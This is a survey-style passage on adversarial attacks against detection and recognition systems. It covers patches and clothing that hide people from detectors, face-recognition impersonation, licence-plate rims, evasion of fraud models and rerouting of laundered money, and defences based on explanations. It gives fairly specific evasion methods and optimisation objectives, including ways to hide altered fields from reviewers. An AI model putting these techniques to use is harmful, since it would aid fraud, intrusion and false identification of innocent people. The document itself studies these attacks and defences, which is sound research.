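In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to make patches more robust by removing fine detail, which blurs when the camera is far away. Their program groups pixels that are close in both position and colour and gives each group its average colour.

The grouping takes place at every step of the optimisation, so the program needs to know how a change to one pixel affects the grouped patch. In a group of four, raising one pixel by 0.4 raises the average, and therefore all four pixels, by 0.1. For one colour channel, with $C$ as the original values and $\hat{C}$ as the grouped ones, the rule is

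$$\frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial C} = A\,\Gamma A^{\top}$$

where the matrix $A$ records which pixel belongs to which group and $\Gamma$ divides by the size of each group. The program can then improve the groups and the attack together. Grouping the pixels only after the optimisation made the patch weaker than one without groups.

Bagley and colleagues built their patches using YOLOv2 and tested them on seven other detectors. They measured average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. The detector scores 100 without a patch, and a lower score means a stronger attack. The last column shows results for whichever of their two patches worked better on the unseen detectors.

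| Detector | Random noise | 2019 patch | Colour-cluster patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.2 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 91.9 | 34.6 | 27.5 |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 88.4 | 80.7 | 78.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| Average of the seven unseen detectors | 89.9 | 60.2 | 55.9 |

The clusters help a little, but the choice of detector matters far more. Against the largest YOLOv5, the optimised patch lowered the score by only 10 points more than random noise did.

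For physical tests, the team placed life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities 2 to 9 metres from a camera and showed each patch on a screen in front of them, so that only the patch changed between tests. The cluster patches beat the 2019 patch at most distances, although the results were erratic. Both kinds of patch failed in most cases on real people who moved and turned. The team also ran physical tests on unseen detectors but wrote that the results were not good enough to report. Published success rates may be too high if other teams leave out similar failures.

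One reason for such failures may be that the parts of a detector can compensate for one another. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, point out that a detector scores boxes, adjusts their positions and then discards overlapping duplicates. If a patch lowers only the scores, the detector may still recover the person from accurate positions. They therefore train their patch to also misplace the boxes and disrupt the removal of duplicates, and they report higher success than earlier patches on several detectors.

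Clothing seems to work better than patches against detectors it wasn't designed to fool. Zhou and colleagues' printed clothes, designed using YOLOv3, hid the wearer from four other detectors in 62.8% to 84.1% of frames. But those detectors were research models that anyone can download, and sign-hiding attacks that worked on such models mostly failed on production cars. Similar tests on commercial surveillance products would be needed to tell whether the clothing mostly fails there too.

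### Evasion with nothing to wear

Detectors also have weak spots that nobody designed. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) filmed a person standing at various distances and angles from a camera. The average confidence of Faster R-CNN ranged from 0.55 to 1.0. They then mapped how confidently a detector finds people in each part of a scene, using hours of footage from street cameras in Tokyo, New York and San Francisco. A path-finding program searched for the route with the lowest peak confidence.

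The benefit was small. For Faster R-CNN, the chosen routes lowered peak confidence by 0.09 on average compared with other routes. The peak still ranged from 0.59 to 0.89 across the recordings, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would probably have detected the pedestrian at least once. The method also requires footage of the scene and knowledge of the detector. These limits make the results better evidence of uneven coverage than of a practical way to avoid detection.

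### How a face becomes a match

A face-recognition model turns a picture of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. Training places pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. To compare a camera picture $x$ with a stored picture $g$, the system measures the distance between their embeddings $f(x)$ and $f(g)$ and declares a match if

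$$d\big(f(x), f(g)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. A door lock may compare the visitor with one stored picture, while a police search compares a suspect with everyone in a database and usually returns a list of the closest candidates.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging from impersonation. Dodging is an untargeted attack, in which the attacker only wants to avoid being recognised. Impersonation is a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the system to match them to a particular other person.

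A toy example shows why impersonation is usually harder than avoiding recognition. Suppose each embedding is a direction on a compass, and two embeddings match if they are at most 40° apart. Anna's stored picture is at 0°, her face at the camera today is at 10°, and Ben's stored picture is at 90°. To avoid being recognized, Anna has to move her embedding past 40°, a shift of just over 30°. To pass as Ben, she has to reach 50°, a shift of 40°. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and far more directions lead away from Anna's picture than towards Ben's, so the gap in difficulty is much larger than in this example.

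The operator cannot solve both problems by changing the threshold. With a stricter threshold of 20°, Anna would have to shift her embedding by 60° to pass as Ben, but a shift of just over 10° would be enough to avoid being recognised as herself. The strict setting suits a door lock, because an unrecognised visitor stays outside, but it makes it easier for wanted people to walk past a camera used to find them.

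### From spectacle frames to reflections

The spectacle frames that NIST counts among the first physical attacks date from 2016. *Face De-Identification* (2026) credits Sharif and colleagues with inventing them and treats them as the model for later attacks on face recognition. An attacker could use the texture printed on the frames for either dodging or impersonation. Sharif's team optimised the texture over many pictures so that it would work in different poses. They also introduced the printability and smoothness terms that Thys and colleagues later used to hide whole people.

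Researchers have since put perturbations on face masks, medical bandages, make-up and 3D-printed shapes that fit over the face, or projected them onto the skin with light. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that many of these attacks need special equipment or a new design for each person.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) fools face recognition with a reflection, leaving the attacker's face untouched. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage trick in which the audience looks through a sheet of glass that also reflects a hidden image. The attack places another person's reflection between the attacker's face and the camera, so the camera records a blend of the two people. The blend can hide the attacker's identity or produce a match to the other person. The attack had a high success rate against five open-source recognition models. It also got past two common safeguards, one for detecting masks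 and photographs held up to the camera and the other for detecting digitally blended faces.

There is little evidence of how well such attacks work on products in use. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) observes that tests of physical attacks rarely include commercial camera systems whose software is secret. Its attack, DiPA, displays the perturbation on a smartphone screen. In tests on commercial online services and a real camera, DiPA was better at dodging than earlier attacks. *Face De-Identification* mentions tests in which 3D shapes defeated four commercial services that check for fake faces, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. These results show that commercial products can fail, but the number of attempts each success took also matters, because many systems lock a user out after a few failures.

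### Number-plate readers

A camera can also identify a person through their car. The drone attack that used a police department's name made a model misidentify a car from its lettering, and a plate reader relies on lettering alone. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) describes an attack on one modern open-source plate reader. The attack can either prevent a correct reading or make the plate reader return a number the attacker chose. The researchers tested it at different distances, angles and lighting conditions.

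The attacker in this test had the plate reader's parameters and source code, and the design was specific to one vehicle, one plate and one reader. A driver who passes many readers from different manufacturers would therefore gain little from the design. The targeted form is more worrying, because the owner of the other plate could be charged a toll, fined or stopped by police.

The researchers describe the attack as street-legal and argue that, without new legislation, operators may have to resort to an imperfect solution, making their readers more robust. A rim's legality depends on how the local law is worded. A rule against covering or altering the plate may not apply to something around it, whereas a rule against interfering with a reader would. Laws on covering the face have similar gaps. France's 2010 ban on covering the face in public applies to a mask but not to a patterned shirt.

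### What a wrong output costs

*MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an intruder who carries a patch disguised as a Van Gogh painting past a surveillance camera. The patch hides the intruder from the detector but not from people, so a guard watching the live picture will notice a stranger with a painting. But if the system shows the guard only the scenes in which it has detected someone, the guard won't see the intruder. Programs that index or search video are also affected by the detector's mistakes, as Yan and colleagues note, so an investigator who later searches the recording for people may not find the right moment.

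The documented false matches are ordinary errors, not attacks, but they show how a false match can harm the person wrongly identified. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes how police in Jacksonville searched for a man who had sold a stolen car. Their software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match, a score that measures how similar two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges, and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

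The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of false matches, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also reports over a dozen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that the software was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. But the only other investigative step that Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which is a weak check on a false match because the software picks people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to pick them too. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, argues that the fault lies in treating a candidate match as grounds for arrest when it should only be a lead for further investigation.

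Large databases make false matches more likely. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that British police run 25,000 searches a month against 19 million custody pictures. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a single search would return 19 wrong people on average. The risk also varies by race, and research for the Home Office found false-positive rates of 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. In January 2026, after a facial recognition error, police held Alvi Choudhury, an Asian software engineer, for nearly ten hours over a burglary 100 miles from his home.

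Live face recognition can lead to an arrest within minutes. Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* reports that police arrested a roofer at a live face-recognition deployment and held him for 24 hours. He had to appear in court before he could clear his name.

An impersonation attack would let the attacker choose who suffers such an error. It might be easier to expose than a natural false match, because the victim need not look anything like the person on camera, but somebody would still have to compare the two faces carefully. Choudhury said the burglar looked about ten years younger than him and had lighter skin and no beard, yet the police say officers compared the pictures before arresting Choudhury.

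A false alarm does less harm than a missed evader, but false alarms happen much more often. An operator can catch more evaders by making the detector more sensitive, but somebody has to check the extra alarms. Shams and colleagues tested a countermeasure that divides each detection's confidence by the average confidence at that location, so a score of 0.4 where the average is 0.5 becomes 0.8. With the SSD detector, the share of people found rose from 18% to 72%, while the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 19%.

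Suppose that SSD examines 1,000 possible sightings in a night, of which 10 are people. At those rates, the countermeasure would raise the number of people caught from two to seven and the number of false alarms from about 50 to nearly 190. A guard who finds that almost every alarm is false may start to ignore them, and an attacker could exploit this by deliberately causing false detections.

### Threat to security or protection of privacy

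Researchers present the same techniques as a danger and as a form of self-defence. Thys and colleagues warn of burglars who evade a building's cameras. Shams and colleagues consider a pedestrian who wants to stay out of live streams that anyone can watch online and stored footage that a hacker might steal. They count nearly 22,000 street cameras in Tokyo. They also published a countermeasure, which would make such a pedestrian easier to detect.

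A pattern that defeats a detector works as well for a burglar as for a pedestrian, so whether its use is defensible depends on who is watching and why. Evasion is easiest to defend in a public street, where people have not agreed to automatic identification, and hardest to defend inside a locked building. The kind of attack also matters, because dodging withholds information about the person who does it, whereas impersonation puts false information about someone else into the record. Impersonation puts even a willing target at risk. Nguyen and colleagues describe an artist, Leo Selvaggio, who sells masks of his own face for $200 so that cameras will identify the wearers as him. If a wearer commits a crime, the police may come looking for Selvaggio.

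Evasion is less reliable for someone protecting their privacy than for an intruder, who needs to succeed only once. A person who wants privacy has to evade detection by every camera on every walk. An organisation that keeps the footage can also search it years later with a detector that the clothing does not fool.

Clothing would not have helped Richardson or Choudhury either, because neither of them was in the footage. The software matched another man's face to a picture of Richardson or Choudhury already in a database. Most privacy tools of this kind change the pixels in digital photographs to make a face harder to recognise, according to *Adversarial Camouflage*. A person can use such a tool on a picture before posting it online, but not on a custody photograph that the police took. Big Brother Watch wants the British police to stop using live face recognition until the government has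 legislated, and to disclose how many innocent people they have put on watchlists.

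## Getting a fraudulent payment scored as legitimate

Unlike a printed pattern, which weakens when a camera captures it, a payment record reaches the bank's software exactly as the payer entered it. Fooling the model is still hard for a fraudster because it scores the payment together with figures that the bank calculates from many other payments.

### From a payment to a decision

A card payment arrives with raw fields such as the amount, the time, the card number, the merchant and the payer's internet address. The bank's software computes further fields from these. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a payment network for which experts had designed about 250 such fields. Some depend on one payment alone, such as the country a phone number belongs to. Others are aggregates, such as the number of payments from the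 same card in the past 24 hours. The software may also compare the payment with an aggregate. If a card's payments over the past week average €40 with a standard deviation of €20, a payment of €200 is eight standard deviations above the average, and the model receives 8 as a separate field.

The model turns all these fields into a risk score. Banks usually combine the model with rules written by people, and Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) assume in *FRAUD-RLA* that a payment goes through only if it passes both. A bank with two thresholds can approve payments with low scores, block those with high scores and send the rest to an analyst.

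Melo and colleagues' model caught 58% of fraudulent online payments at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest ones. Frauds made up 1.2% of the online payments in their data, so out of 100,000 payments the model would flag about 700 frauds and nearly 1,000 honest payments. A bank would flag more honest payments for each fraud it caught, because the data included every card with a fraud on it but only 5% of the others.

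### What a fraudster can change

Someone who pays with a stolen card can choose the amount and the shop but not the card's history. Lunghi and colleagues sort a payment's data fields into those the fraudster controls (such as the amount), those they know but do not control (such as the card number), and those they cannot see (such as the card's earlier payments).

Many fields accept only certain values. A card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard, although an image attack applied to a payment record may produce exactly that. Fields also have to agree with one another. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, give the example of a loan, whose monthly instalment $q$ follows from the amount $A$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

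$$q = A\,\frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack that lowers the amount to $9,000 must also lower the instalment to $298.93, or a simple check can reject the record before the model scores it.

Because aggregates link a payment to the ones around it, a change that makes one field look normal can make another look suspicious. Suppose the thief splits the €200 payment into four payments of €50. If the card's average stays at €40, each payment is only half a standard deviation above it, but the number of new payments rises from one to four, and the total for the day is still €200.

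Most changes also have drawbacks for the fraudster. A smaller payment brings in less money, and a fresh card has to be bought or stolen. Testing the bank's model is also risky because, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, every query is a real payment that may get the card blocked. NIST reports that a recent black-box attack needed fewer than 1,000 queries. That is modest for an image model, but a fraudster could lose hundreds of cards that way. The payment doesn't have to look innocent to a person, though, since analysts see only the most suspicious ones.

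The fraudster's problem is therefore to find the cheapest change $\delta$ to a payment $x$ that gets it accepted:

$$\min_{\delta}\; C(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s\big(\varphi(x+\delta,\,H)\big) \le \tau, \quad x+\delta \in V, \quad \delta_i = 0 \;\text{ for }\; i \notin E$$

$C$ is the cost of the change. $\varphi$ computes the model's input fields from the altered payment and the history $H$ of other payments. $s$ is the risk score, and $\tau$ is the threshold. $V$ is the set of valid records, and $E$ is the set of fields the fraudster can edit. In a digital attack on an image, there is no history, every pixel is editable, and the only validity rule is that each value stays within the permitted range.

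Few published attacks respect all these limits. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that present 61 attacks on models for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Only 13 of the studies accounted for all three of uneditable fields, permitted values and dependencies between fields. Only 15 tested whether the attack transfers to another model, 11 considered whether the altered record would look plausible, and one measured success by the money a bank would lose.

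### Image attacks adapted to loan applications

Cartella and colleagues were among the first to adapt image attacks to fraud detection. They ran three black-box attacks from a public software library against the loan model with the threshold of 0.192, using 82 bad applications that the model had caught. Two of the attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, start from a record that the model accepts and move it towards the rejected application as long as the model accepts the result. The third, ZOO, estimates the gradient from the model's scores.

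None of the attacks worked at first. The software assumed a threshold of 0.5 and stopped as soon as a score fell below it, so it counted an application with a score of 0.3 as a success although the lender would still reject it. In ZOO, the assumption was part of the loss function, which Cartella and colleagues replaced with

$$f(t) = \max\big(s(t) - \tau,\; -\nu\big)$$

where $s(t)$ is the risk score of application $t$. With $\nu = 0$, the loss reaches its minimum only once the score is at or below the real threshold. A larger $\nu$ pushes the score further down, which helps if the attacker plans to use the record on a different model.

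All three attacks then succeeded every time, but they produced many impossible values, such as a number other than 0 or 1 in a yes-or-no field. The team added a step that rounds each value to the nearest permitted one and restores any field the applicant cannot edit.

They also wanted the altered applications to get past a human reviewer. Boundary and HopSkipJump look for the smallest change, so the team gave each field a weight in the measure of size:

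$$w_i = \alpha h_i + \beta\big[(1-h_i)(1-v_i) + h_i v_i\big]$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if reviewers usually check the field and 0 if not, and $v_i$ is the field's importance to the model. Changing a field that reviewers usually check and that matters greatly to the model ($v_i = 1$) has the full weight $\alpha + \beta$, while changing an equally important field that they don't usually check has no weight, so the attack tends to change the unchecked field.

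| Attack | Success, threshold of 0.5 | Success, real threshold | Impossible values before rounding | Checked fields changed, ordinary measure | Checked fields changed, weighted measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0% | 100% | 47.6% | 592 | 214 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 100% | 87.0% | 554 | 465 |
| ZOO | 0% | 100% | 1.6% | 159 | 133 |

With the weights, the Boundary attack changed fewer than three checked fields per application, down from about seven. In one example, the ZOO attack changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and got the loan accepted.

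Success was much lower on a deployed fraud system, which the team does not identify. They used a substitute model to build 44 altered transactions, then submitted them to the system. It scored 35 of them lower than the originals and accepted six without human review, a success rate of 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%. Even 6% might be profitable for a fraudster with many cards, but the 100% success rate in the laboratory clearly does not predict how often the attack works on a deployed system.

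### An attack on 492 card frauds

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a public set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, that European cardholders made over two days in 2013. They trained a logistic model that caught 92% of the frauds in the test data with a precision of 0.17. They then applied FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, to the frauds the model had caught, moving every field by 2.2. The model then caught only 56% of the frauds, and its precision fell to 0.11.

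These figures are consistent. For every 100 frauds, the original model caught 92 and raised about 450 false alarms. After the attack it caught only 56, while the false alarms stayed the same because the legitimate payments had not been altered. Frauds were therefore 56 of about 506 alerts, which gives the precision of 0.11.

The team also gave 36 of the successful examples to a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, and 34 got past it. A forest has no gradient, so this suggests that an attack can transfer between very different types of model. The evidence would be stronger if the team had also tested random changes of the same size, which might have fooled the forest too. Fok and colleagues also make an error in reporting the forest's results, giving its precision as 1.00 and its recall as 0.95. Their table of its outputs shows five false alarms and no missed frauds, which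 would make the precision 0.95 and the recall 1.00.

### Changes that no fraudster can make

The larger problem is that the attack changed values a fraudster cannot enter directly. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers replaced all the original fields except time and amount with 28 principal components. Each component is a weighted mixture of the original fields, and the publishers released neither the fields nor the weights. To shift all 28 components by 2.2 in the chosen directions, a fraudster would have to find a real payment whose fields produced exactly those values, and there may be no such payment.

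FGSM also moved time and amount by 2.2, but in their original units. In the example Fok and colleagues give, the payment took place 2.2 seconds later and the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53. FGSM moves every field by the same number, whatever the field means, so the small relative change in these two fields reflects only their units. It doesn't support the team's conclusion that adversarial perturbations target abstract features instead of raw transaction details.

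The perturbation was large. In the printed example, the 28 components of the original fraud lie about 10.7 from zero, which represents the average payment. The attack moved them by about 11.6, which is more than the distance between that fraud and an average payment.

Zeng and colleagues attacked a small neural network on the same dataset with a much smaller perturbation limit of a tenth of a standard deviation per field. No prediction changed, although the frauds ranked lower. The test set contained only about ten frauds, so this result is weak evidence that the model is safe. But it suggests that the drop to 0.56 depends heavily on the size of the perturbation.

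### A plateau that should not be there

Fok and colleagues report that recall stayed at 0.56 when they tried steps larger than 2.2. They suggest that very large changes make a fraud look unrealistic and so easier to detect. That could happen with some models, but not with logistic regression, which only adds up weighted fields and has no measure of how unusual a record is.

As in the toy fraud model, FGSM moves every field against its weight, so a larger step lowers the logit further. A large enough step must make the model score every fraudulent payment as legitimate, so recall should fall to zero.

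A likely cause of the plateau is rounding. For a fraud with the logit $z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to field $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = -\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big)\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the field's weight in the model. If the model is very sure that a payment is fraudulent, $\sigma(z)$ is so close to 1 that a computer may store it as exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens once $z$ exceeds about 17. The factor $1 - \sigma(z)$ is then zero, and so is the whole gradient. Zero has no sign, so FGSM leaves the payment unchanged, however large the step. The printed perturbations contain small errors typical of 32-bit arithmetic, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. A bug, or a limit on how far the software may move a value, could also produce a plateau.

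One could easily check whether the attack changed the frauds that the model still caught. If it did not, the 0.56 reflects a failure of the attack and is not evidence of a limit on what attackers can do. An attacker could avoid the problem by using the signs of the weights directly.

### How much the limits protect a model

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of requiring an attack to respect the rules of the data. They attacked neural networks trained on several public datasets, first without restrictions and then with a program that repaired the record after every step and prevented changes to fields a customer cannot edit. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect model.

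| Dataset | No attack | Unrestricted attack | Attack within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online card payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The restrictions protected one card model almost completely and the other substantially, but did not protect the loan model. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the fields each model relies on. A loan model relies partly on what applicants report about themselves, whereas the model for online payments relies mostly on fields that the payment company fills in.

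The stage at which researchers apply the rules matters just as much. If they run an unrestricted attack on the loan data and then discard the invalid records, an average of 3.7 successful examples remain, and the model looks safe. If the attack follows the rules from the start, it produces about 2,832 successful examples from a test set of roughly 26,800 loans. These counts cover every change in the model's output, so some may be good loans that the attack caused the model to reject.

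The two card results probably overstate the protection, because the attack could never change a category such as the card type, while a real fraudster can use another type of card. The software stores each category as a set of ones and zeros, and the attack could change each number by at most 0.1. The repair step then selected the category with the largest value, which was always the original one.

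### Carrying a change through to the aggregates

Melo and colleagues base their attack on what a fraudster does. The attack changes the raw fields of a payment and then recalculates everything that depends on them, a process they call attack propagation. If payments on a card total €1,200 over the past hour, including the current payment of €100, lowering that payment to €50 reduces the total to €1,150. If the fraudster switches to a new card, the number of payments on the card resets to one.

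Changing the time is harder to handle because moving a payment by three hours gives it a different 24-hour window containing different payments. Recalculating the aggregates exactly for every trial would take too long. For busy merchants, one payment barely changes the aggregate, so the program looks up its average value at the new time. For a single card with few payments, a separate model estimates the new value.

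The team interviewed fraud experts and scored each change by how difficult it is for a fraudster to make, with all the changes together adding up to 100. Hiding the network address scores 3, faking the location 4, changing the time up to 18, and changing the amount up to 26. Replacing only the card number scores 33, and switching to an entirely different card scores 49. The numbers are illustrative, but the order is plausible, because software can disguise an address in seconds while a fraudster has to obtain each new card.

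The program used the model's score after each trial to search for attacks, which is more information than a real fraudster has. The best search method tried every available change at each step and kept the one that lowered the score most. Even random changes succeeded in about 20% to 80% of cases, depending on the budget, and the success rate jumped once the budget allowed a new card number.

Melo and colleagues then used adversarial training to make the model more robust. In each round, the program attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, and the model trained on the results. Moderate attacks reduced the original model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones made it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this loss.

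When nobody attacked, the models trained against attacks scored 4% to 7% lower than the original model, with the largest loss for those trained against the strongest attacks. The score is the average share of frauds caught at thresholds that flag no more than 1% of honest payments. The original model scored 0.42, so a 7% loss would mean a score of about 0.39. During tuning, the configuration the team chose had lost only about 1%, so a bank that relies on its tuning data may underestimate the loss.

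Whether hardening a fraud-detection model is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters adapt to the model, which a bank may not know. Suppose an attack lowers the ordinary model's performance by 30% but doesn't affect the hardened model's. If hardening lowers performance by 4% without attacks, it becomes worthwhile once about 13% of frauds involve such an attack. If it lowers performance by 7%, the threshold is about 23%. The threshold is higher if attacks also lower the hardened model's performance.

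Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training was the best defence for their neural networks when the attack followed the rules. On the loan data, it raised the score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the original model's score without an attack. Clipping extreme values, a simpler defence, did not help on any dataset.

### Learning from declined payments

A fraudster who cannot see the model or its scores still learns whether each payment went through. Lunghi and colleagues built an attack, FRAUD-RLA, that uses only this feedback. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. For each stolen card, the program takes the fields the fraudster knows as input and draws values for the fields the fraudster controls from a probability distribution. It receives a reward of 1 if the payment is accepted and nothing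 if it is declined, and shifts the distribution towards values that worked.

The program has a limited number of attempts, so it has to balance trying new values against using those that already work. Earlier attacks on bank fraud models largely avoided this problem by learning from a set of past transactions before the first fraud, but such data is hard to obtain. They also assumed that the criminal had installed malware on the victim's device to read the account's past payments, which is much harder than stealing a card number. Lunghi and colleagues report that FRAUD-RLA was effective without such data or malware, on three datasets and against two fraud-detection systems.

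The fraud model may also change while the attacker is still learning how to evade it. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that researchers have developed most attacks against static systems, whereas many real applications process a continuous stream of data. A bank that retrains its model can stop a pattern from working soon after a fraudster finds it.

Banks can also study this learning process to improve their detectors. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PaySeqGen, a program that infers from real sequences of fraudulent payments which rewards would explain the fraudsters' choices. It then generates new sequences that reflect how fraudsters respond to the result of each payment, and the bank trains its detector on them. In tests at the payment company Ant International,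 PaySeqGen improved detection more than earlier methods of generating artificial frauds did.

### Rerouting laundered money

Models that detect money laundering often examine a network of accounts, since a single transfer may look harmless even when the pattern around it does not. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested whether launderers could avoid detection by rerouting the money. The attacker could redirect illegal transfers only to other criminal accounts, and could not change their sender, amount or time, or alter any honest transfers.

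A transfer goes to one account or another, so its recipient can't be changed in the small steps that a gradient method needs. The team therefore gave each transfer a probability of being redirected and split that probability among the possible new recipients. If a transfer has a 40% chance of being redirected and account C has half of that chance, the model treats the transfer as 60% to the old recipient and 20% to C. The program adjusts these probabilities using the gradient, then draws 50 actual sets of transfers from them and keeps the most damaging set.

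On two synthetic datasets from IBM, the attack reduced the area under the precision–recall curve by up to a fifth when it rerouted half of the illegal transfers. When it rerouted 5% or fewer, the area fell by less than 5%. Random rerouting did much less damage. After adversarial training, the full attack did about as much harm as random rerouting had done to the original model. Performance without an attack changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

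The attacker in this test knew the model's parameters and the whole network of transfers, which a launderer is unlikely to know. The test also left out the practical risks of rerouting money, such as that a criminal who sends it to another gang's account may not get it back.

### What criminals are known to do

Melo and colleagues list changes of amount, timing, card and location as common moves by fraudsters. These moves are evasion in the ordinary sense and require no knowledge of machine learning. PaySeqGen also learns from real sequences, and it models how fraudsters adjust after a payment succeeds or fails. But most fraudsters do not appear to consider the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a newly stolen card, according to earlier research that Lunghi and colleagues cite.

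Heijmans and colleagues describe splitting large transfers and staying below reporting thresholds as documented money-laundering tactics. But *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), which they cite for the general point that criminals structure their transactions to avoid detection, found no evidence of splitting in real data. The paper tested whether launderers knew the thresholds that trigger an alert. In simulations, its method could detect such splitting when it affected as few as 0.1% to 0.5% of transactions.

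Launderers may still split payments. The study assumed, without testing it, that they would aim just below the threshold. Banks also keep their alert thresholds secret, while many legal reporting thresholds are public, so criminals may avoid the reporting thresholds without knowing the alert thresholds.

None of these works documents a criminal who computed a gradient or trained a substitute model to get a payment accepted. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the bank would see only a payment that looked ordinary. Trial and error may also be enough for most fraudsters.

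### What missed frauds and false alarms cost

Zeng and colleagues put worldwide losses from card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024. The total covers all card fraud, most of which presumably involves no attack on a model, so it indicates the money at stake rather than the losses from adversarial examples.

Fok and colleagues' model has a precision of 0.17, so it raises about five false alarms for each real fraud it flags. At the rate of fraud in their data, a million payments would include about 1,730 frauds. The model would catch roughly 1,590 of them and flag about 7,800 legitimate payments. Under the attack, it would miss about 760 frauds instead of 140, and raise eight false alarms for each fraud caught instead of five.

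If the bank blocked every flagged payment, a customer who made 200 legitimate payments a year could expect one or two refusals. Some customers would switch to another card, and shops would lose sales. If analysts instead spent five minutes reviewing each flagged payment, they would need about 780 hours for the million payments, including about 650 hours on honest customers' payments.

A bank can respond to an attack by lowering the score at which it flags payments, but this causes more false alarms. An analyst with hundreds of cases waiting has little time for each and may rely on the software's list of the fields that raised the score, a list that an attacker might also forge.

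## Explanations as a second check on the output

An explanation gives a reviewer something to check besides the output. If an attack caused the output, the explanation may point to a part of the input that should not have mattered, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

### Why an attack should show up

An attack makes a model rely on something it would normally ignore, and an explanation is supposed to show what the model relied on. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Explanations that haven't been manipulated also tend to highlight a backdoor trigger, and a printed patch should stand out for the same reason. A faint perturbation spread over the whole image has no single location but can still alter the heat map, as Zhang and colleagues' ordinary adversarial images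 did.

A reviewer usually sees only the map of the altered input, without the original for comparison, and so can spot the alteration only if that map looks wrong. Maps of unaltered inputs can look wrong too. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) applied seven explainers to one suspicious sequence of computer log entries. Three gave the highest score to an entry that an experienced security analyst thought should not have counted.

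### Detecting attacks automatically

A program can compare maps more consistently than a person. Bhusal and colleagues used PGD to attack classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, then measured how widely the scores in each gradient map varied. One of their measures was the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score $M_i$ from the middle score:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_i\,\big|M_i - \mathrm{median}(M)\big|$$

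A toy map with one bright spot and scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 has a MAD of 1, while a more uneven map with scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 has a MAD of 2. The other measure was based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores. The program rejected any image whose value fell on the wrong side of a threshold.

| Images | Measure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Interquartile range | 99.4% | 93.6% |
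| Digits | MAD | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Colour photographs | Interquartile range | 90.1% | 82.9% |
| Colour photographs | MAD | 99.6% | 93.5% |

The best results depend on choices a defender would have to make in advance. Of the two measures, the one that worked better on digits worked worse on photographs. A high MAD indicated an attack on a digit, but a low MAD indicated an attack on a photograph. The method did not work with integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. Bhusal and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for large images and unable to detect some stronger attacks.

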